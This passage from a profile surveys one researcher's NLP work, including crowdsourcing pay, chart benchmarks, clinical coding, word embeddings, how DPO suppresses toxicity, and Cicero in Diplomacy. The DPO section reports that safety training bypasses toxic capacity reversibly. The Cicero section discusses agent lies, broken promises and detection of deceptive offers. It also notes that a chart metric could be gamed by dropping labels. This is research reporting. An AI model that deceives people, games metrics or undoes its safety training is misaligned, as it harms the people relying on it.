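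The loop also produces better training data. In a separate experiment, BERT scored 83.6% on restricted paraphrases after training on ordinary ones and 97.6% after training on restricted ones. A mixture of ordinary paraphrases, restricted ones and paraphrases of unusual examples worked best overall.

### Unpaid dues on Mechanical Turk

Workers in that study earned five cents per paraphrase on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known crowd work platform. They would have had to write four a minute to make $12 an hour, the rate Kummerfeld aimed for in his next study of crowd work.

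Kummerfeld's *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) examines low-paid work that researchers' hourly rates don't reflect. Many researchers who pay fairly admit only workers who have already completed a certain number of approved tasks, so new workers have to reach that number on tasks that pay badly. The median wage on the platform was $2.54 an hour, below the US federal minimum of $7.25.

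Papers rarely report how many tasks workers must have completed to qualify, so Kummerfeld checked Amazon's own advice, worker forums, blogs and course materials, and concluded that 5,000 or more was common. To estimate how long this takes, he used workers' reports on Reddit, which ranged from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months. At an assumed 20 hours a week, that is almost 200 hours, or 140 seconds per task. At the median wage, a worker would earn about $500 in that time.

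This rough estimate comes from a few discussion threads, and people who post about reaching 5,000 tasks may not be typical. The abstract also describes the 2.25 months as full-time effort, but the estimate assumes 20 hours a week. The same work would take about five full-time weeks.

Kummerfeld then tested whether the requirement predicts good work. He recruited fifteen groups of about fifteen workers each. The groups differed in how many approved tasks their workers had and in the percentage of their work that requesters had approved. In one task, a simplified form of coreference resolution, workers marked every mention of two people or things in a short document. In the other, workers rated how positive or negative short texts were.

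The approval percentage mattered on both tasks. Among workers below 99%, fewer than a quarter in any group did well on coreference. The number of approved tasks was a weaker guide to quality. Among workers at 99% or above, those with more approved tasks did better on coreference, but on the rating task the groups with a middling number did worse than those with the fewest or the most. Kummerfeld concluded that researchers could lower the requirement to 2,500 approved tasks, and sometimes further, without losing much quality. In a follow-up that required at least 1,000 approved tasks and 99% approval, 60 of 92 workers did well on coreference.

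Each group had fifteen people, so one person changes the result by almost seven percentage points, and the finer patterns could be due to chance. Workers also chose whether to take part, and 657 opened the coreference task but left without completing it, more of them from the groups that performed well. Kummerfeld points out that relying on the approval percentage gives more power to requesters who reject good work unfairly. He recommends dropping the task-count requirement or running a trial to find the lowest number that works. A promising alternative is to offer a short paid task that almost anyone can do, then invite back those who did it well.

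### Charts that people actually make

Kummerfeld's fellowship was on systems that write code for charts on request, and in Sydney his group asked whether benchmarks for these systems resemble real use. In *Do Text-to-Vis Benchmarks Test Real Use of Visualisations?*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2024) compared public code, including about 850,000 Python files and notebooks, with three benchmarks. Because charting tools use different names for the same features, they first built a table that matched about 850 settings across four tools to 62 common features, such as axis titles.

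Two of the benchmarks, nvBench and ChartDialogs, differed clearly from real use. ChartDialogs had too many pie charts and too few scatter plots. Both rarely tested features that people often set, such as titles and axis limits. Programs in nvBench used 4.6 different charting functions on average, while public code for the same tool used 10.7. The third benchmark, PlotCoder, matched the public code well in chart types and features, but its programs were simpler. It also came without the data to plot, so nobody could run its code and look at the charts.

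Public code shows how programmers make charts, and people who use an application such as Tableau may want other things. Still, a year later another group reached a similar view of the existing benchmarks. *Text2Vis* (2025) criticises their limited chart types and weak connection to real work, and offers a new benchmark.

The Sydney group published its own replacement, *VisCodeBench* (Nguyen, Elton and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The group collected 2,672 charts from course notebooks, scientific papers and the website Our World in Data. For the scientific charts, they wrote to about 30,000 researchers and received 1,151 usable submissions. They keep the full dataset private so that developers cannot train on it.

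They score each system on seven measures, and a system can do well on one and worse on another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced a chart for every request when it ran on the model Opus 4.7. But the data in its charts scored only 0.81 out of 1 for similarity to the original data on the scientific charts, and 0.69 on those from Our World in Data. On the course notebooks, the same agent did slightly better with Gemma 4, a much smaller model that anyone can download, than with Opus 4.7.

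A measure of text spacing from earlier work by Kummerfeld's own group illustrates his worry. On the Our World in Data charts, the best system overall got the worst spacing score, and the weakest system got the best. The score adds up over all the text in a chart, so charts with more labels tend to lose more points. A developer who optimised for it could do well by leaving labels out.

VisCodeBench is also less natural than one might expect from its sources. Many of the scientists' requests were too vague or looked machine-written, so GPT-5 drafted new ones and experts revised them. For the Our World in Data charts, the group used OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5 to reconstruct the plotted data and discarded charts that Codex could not reproduce in three attempts, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

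### Clinical coding

Hospitals assign standard codes to each patient's diagnoses and procedures for billing, planning and research. Trained coders do this by reading the medical notes, which is slow. In *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025) argue that research on automating this work uses unrealistic tests. For example, many evaluations cover only the 50 most common codes, although hospitals use thousands. They make eight recommendations for better evaluation and also suggest building tools that assist coders instead of replacing them.

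In *Less is More*, Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried to make automatic coding more efficient and easier to check. A discharge summary, the report on a patient's hospital stay, contains a lot that is irrelevant to coding. Their system first finds the medical terms in it, such as disorders, procedures and drugs. It then drops normal findings and anything the doctor ruled out or mentioned only hypothetically. A second model predicts the codes from the remaining terms, kept in their original order. One of the researchers, who has a medical degree, annotated 400 summaries by hand to train the first step.

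This cut the median summary from 1,627 words to 353 and left 22% of the text overall. Training the code-predicting model took 10.9 hours instead of 28.8, and the F-score over all code assignments fell only from 59.6% to 58.8%. The shorter text also makes the predictions easier to explain. This method can show the whole phrase "heart failure with preserved ejection fraction" as the reason for a code, where the usual method might highlight only "heart". Two later papers on medical coding by other researchers, *Code Like Humans* (2025) and *From Documents to Spans* (2026), cite both Sydney papers.

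The shortcut seems to reduce accuracy most on rare codes. When every code counts equally, however rare, the F-score fell from 26.1% to 24.8%, a relative loss about four times as large as the small loss in the overall score. A researcher who watched only the overall score would hardly notice. The comparison rests on one training run per version and on records from a single American hospital. With either version, the model got every code right for fewer than one summary in 200, so a human coder would still have to check nearly all of them.

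## Experiments on language models, trials with people, and public comments on AI

### Word embeddings that change from run to run

By 2018, researchers throughout NLP used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Most methods for training embeddings start from random numbers, but few researchers had asked whether a second run would give the same result. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea tested this in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) by finding a word's ten nearest neighbours in each of two sets of embeddings. They defined the word's stability as the percentage of neighbours that the two sets share.

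For example, they trained word2vec, a popular embedding method, three times on the same *New York Times* arts articles, changing only the random start. "Metropolitan" and "national" were among the ten nearest neighbours of "international" every time, but "ballet" appeared in only two of the runs and "jazz" in one. On average, two runs shared four of the ten neighbours, a stability of 40%. Some instability is normal for rare words, because there is little text to learn them from. Surprisingly, words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable too.

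To find out why, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 2,521 words, seven collections of text and three embedding methods. It explained about 30% of the variation in stability. The type of word mattered (numerals averaged 47%, punctuation marks 22%), and embeddings agreed more when they came from the same kind of text. GloVe was the most stable method. The paper also calls the order of the training text important, because the model's largest weights were for how early a word first appears. But removing those features only reduced the variation explained from 30.1% to 29.1%, so the overall effect looks small. Of the three methods, order affects only word2vec, so the overall figure may partly hide its importance there.

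Unstable embeddings do less damage when a system can adjust them. A program that labels parts of speech scored 95.5% when training could change the embeddings and 85.0% when it could not, and training changed the unstable ones most. Instability is a greater risk for researchers who study the embeddings themselves, for instance to trace how a word's use has changed. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, a 2020 follow-up by another group, measured how many of a system's predictions change when it is trained on a different set of embeddings. In *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2021) found that stability is also related to features of a language such as its affixes and grammatical gender.

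At Michigan, Kummerfeld also worked with Andrew Lee on programs that judge whether a reply is empathetic. For *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* (2023), they and two colleagues built a simple program that uses only the reply, not the message it answers. It did about as well as other systems on standard benchmarks. When the researchers changed the earlier message so that the reply was no longer empathetic, existing systems still labelled the reply empathetic.

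### How preference training reduces toxic output

A language model trained on web text can reproduce the insults and obscenities in that text. Developers reduce this by training the model further on examples of which outputs people prefer. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai, Kummerfeld and colleagues studied what such training changes inside a model.

They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of continuations of the same prompt. For a prompt *w*, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, training reduces this quantity:

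$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid w)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability for a continuation, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability from the model being trained, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1 and *L* is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, *L* falls to about 0.22.

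The model was GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. To locate toxicity, the researchers used about 560,000 labelled online comments to train a simple classifier that detects toxic comments from the model's internal state. The classifier was 94% accurate and gave them a "toxic direction" in that state. They looked for the neurons whose lists point most nearly in this direction. One mainly promoted obscenities, and another promoted words such as "idiots" and "smug". Subtracting a single neuron's list from the internal state reduced the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that these lists affect the output.

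For DPO, the researchers made 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. They tested the model on 1,199 prompts known to produce extremely toxic text and scored the output with an automatic tool. DPO reduced the average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

DPO barely changed the model's weights and left the toxic neurons in place. These neurons were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the internal state away from the regions that activate them. DPO had therefore bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. The researchers also showed that the change was reversible, which may help explain why safety training can fail.

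Later work by Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, supports the bypass but disputes how it happens. They repeated the analysis on GPT2-medium and three newer models with two to eight billion parameters. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT2-medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% or less in the other two, so those neurons do not explain most of the effect.

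Most of the reduction came from small shifts across all the neurons. Roughly half moved the state away from the toxic direction and the rest moved it towards it, with a net reduction. Lee and colleagues had already found that the weight changes were small and widely spread, but thought they worked by keeping the toxic neurons inactive. The new results suggest that the small shifts mostly reduce toxicity directly. In all four models, the neurons' lists were almost the same before and after DPO, as in the first study. Lee was a senior author of the second paper too, so it partly corrects his own work and is not an independent reply.

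The original study covers one small model from 2019, one training method and one kind of bad behaviour. The reanalysis tests newer models, but they are also small by current standards, and it uses the same kind of training data. It is not yet known whether the account holds for the largest models, which go through several kinds of training.

### Playing Diplomacy with Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Each turn, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so anyone can break a promise. Kummerfeld first worked on a version without messages. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games, and it beat the popular rule-based programs.

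In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an agent that combines a language model with a strategy engine and plays the full game of Diplomacy in English. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league. Meta said Cicero could work out whose support it would need later and plan how to win that player over, but the score does not show whether talking to other players helped.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure strategy and communication separately. They ran 24 games with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players were equally good. Supply centre counts are better evidence of its skill. Cicero averaged more supply centres than the human players with each of the seven powers, from 4.1 against 3.9 for Italy to 7.9 against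 1.0 for Austria.

To measure persuasion, the researchers had players enter their planned moves before negotiating. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move and had not already planned it. A parser picked out the suggestions by turning each message into a formal representation of its meaning, much as a semantic parser turns a question into a query. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages.

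The researchers told players beforehand that they would face a bot, and by the end of a game players could usually tell which opponents were Cicero. Some may have ignored good suggestions because they came from a machine. Players distrusted Cicero, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from people. Yet Cicero appeared to break fewer promises than people did, though this comparison is shaky because only about half of the broken promises flagged by the detection program were real. People identified only five of the 45 lies they told each other.

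In another 180 games, Cicero played only against copies of itself, and three of the seven copies could send messages. The most useful kind of message, limited to moves, gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, too little to distinguish from no gain. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Jonathan May, one of the researchers, called Cicero's messages "garbage" that repeats what earlier players have said and does not reflect what Cicero is doing. This seems too strong, given how rarely Cicero broke its promises. The games also do not measure how persuasive newer models are, since Cicero's language model is small and dates from 2022.

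#### Advice for players

Cicero was strong at strategy but weak at communication, which suggested that it could also be used as an adviser. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) built a version that suggests moves and messages but leaves the decisions to the player. They tested it in twelve games with 41 players, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. Each turn, the system randomly gave a player advice on moves, messages, both or neither.

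Novices accepted 32.6% of the move advice and experienced players 6.4%. Both groups accepted far less of the message advice. Players gained the most supply centres when they had both kinds of advice, while message advice alone was associated with worse results. The differences were only a few hundredths of a supply centre per turn. The researchers conclude that novices with advice can compete with experienced players, but much of the evidence comes from five games in which novices received both kinds.

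They also suggest that reading advice helps even when players do not follow it. The experiment does not establish this, because a player could reject a set of suggested moves and still use some of them. Novices did not copy the advice blindly, though, since their moves matched it less closely at the end of a turn than at the start. The advice was biased towards Cicero's style of play and could recommend attacking a power the player wanted as an ally.

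#### Detecting deceptive offers

A second tool warns players about offers that are too good to be true. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's ability to estimate how good a position is for each player. Suppose one player, the proposer, asks another, the recipient, to make the move *r* and promises to make *p* in return. Without the deal, the recipient would play $r_0$ and the proposer $p_0$. Write *V* for the recipient's estimated future reward and *W* for the proposer's, each depending on the recipient's move and then the proposer's. Three differences can reveal a trick:

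| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | $V(r, p) - V(r_0, p)$ | what the recipient gains by accepting if the proposer keeps the promise |
| Switch | $V(r, p) - V(r, p_0)$ | what the recipient loses if the proposer breaks it |
| Edge | $W(r, p_0) - W(r_0, p_0)$ | what the proposer gains if the recipient accepts and the proposer breaks the promise |

A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from earlier human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies (precision 0.95, recall 0.238). For comparison, the researchers asked Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, to judge the messages directly. It found 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, and over 90% of those it flagged were not lies.

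The classifier's few warnings are therefore much easier to trust, but it missed 61 lies. Two thirds of these contained no explicit proposal of a move, so the system had nothing to calculate. The stated goal is high recall, which the system does not achieve. On a larger collection of games that included Cicero, precision fell to 0.73. The study used only existing games, so it is not known whether players would act on the warnings or do better with them.

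### Helping people notice and correct AI's mistakes

Database queries raise a similar problem, because a user who cannot read SQL cannot tell whether a system has written the right query. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, had the system explain its query step by step in plain English. If a step is wrong, for instance because it selects Monday's courses instead of Friday's, the user edits the explanation and the system corrects the query. In experiments on several datasets and a study with 24 people, this approach did better than several leading systems of the time.

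Users must notice an AI system's mistake before they can correct it. Kummerfeld's work with Elena Glassman at Harvard focuses on that first step. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024), a working draft, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld argue that an interface should help people notice the choices an AI system has made for them and give them enough context to judge those choices.

Their main example is a Google search that Glassman made about how the chance of having twins changes with age. An AI-generated answer gave rates of 5.1% to 6.9% for women over 35. A second answer on the page seemed to confirm these numbers, but it came from the same source. When she opened that source, she found that the figures applied only to women using assisted reproduction. The answers had also left out the rate for younger women, which was even higher. The results page gave no sign of either omission. In another search,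 two answers about folate in pregnancy differed by a factor of ten, an obvious conflict that led her to check.

Kummerfeld wrote most of an example about exploring large collections of documents. Software often displays each document as a dot and places similar documents close together. The positions depend on lists of numbers, much like word embeddings, that may not capture the similarities a user cares about. To check, the user has to point at one dot after another and remember each document's contents, as in the card game Memory.

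The authors name one interface that they believe meets their standard. It keeps a document's full text instead of summarising it, and makes the less important words fainter but still readable. Readers can skim the darker words and look at the rest when something seems to be missing. They may still overlook a faint word that matters, and the authors warn in the draft that people often miss what is in plain sight. The draft supports its argument with examples and does not report a new experiment. A later study, *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), applies the idea to law. It reports interviews with legal experts who tried prototypes that find and display existing text without generating any.

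Kummerfeld's group has also asked people to judge AI work with no obvious errors. In *Do LLMs Generate Creative and Visually Accessible Data visualisations?*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2024) surveyed people about charts made with GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. The charts were novel but not surprising, and did worse than charts from human-written code on every measure of creativity and accessibility.

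### Comments on DeepSeek and the pace of AI

Kummerfeld's most detailed public comments on the AI industry are about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable chatbot caused US technology shares to fall in January 2025. In the University of Sydney's *Why DeepSeek's AI leap only puts China in front for now* (2025), he disagreed with many commentators' predictions that demand for AI chips would drop and that China would hold a lasting lead.

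He credited DeepSeek with two main advances. It had found ways for computers to calculate and communicate at the same time, so they spent less time waiting for each other. It had also improved the last phase of training, in which a model generates outputs and learns which are better, by comparing many outputs at once. He considered this a significant step, but not a fundamental change like the rise of neural networks in the 2010s. Because DeepSeek had published its methods, others could use them, and he expected the lead to move "back and forth between companies".

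He also argued that cheaper training could increase demand for chips, because more companies could afford to train their own models, researchers could run more experiments, and the largest companies could combine the new methods with their greater resources.

The forecast about the lead has been correct so far. In December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind.

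When Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government devices in February 2025, Kummerfeld called the move prudent because users had no control over what happened to the data they gave the chatbot. In the University of Sydney's *Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices* (2025), he added that Australia could still use the science behind DeepSeek to build its own systems without that risk.

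He has been less willing to predict the pace of AI as a whole. In his undated interview with the University of Sydney, he asked whether rapid advances would continue or progress with neural networks would slow, as he says it did with the statistical methods of the 1990s and 2000s. He expected the technology to spread either way.
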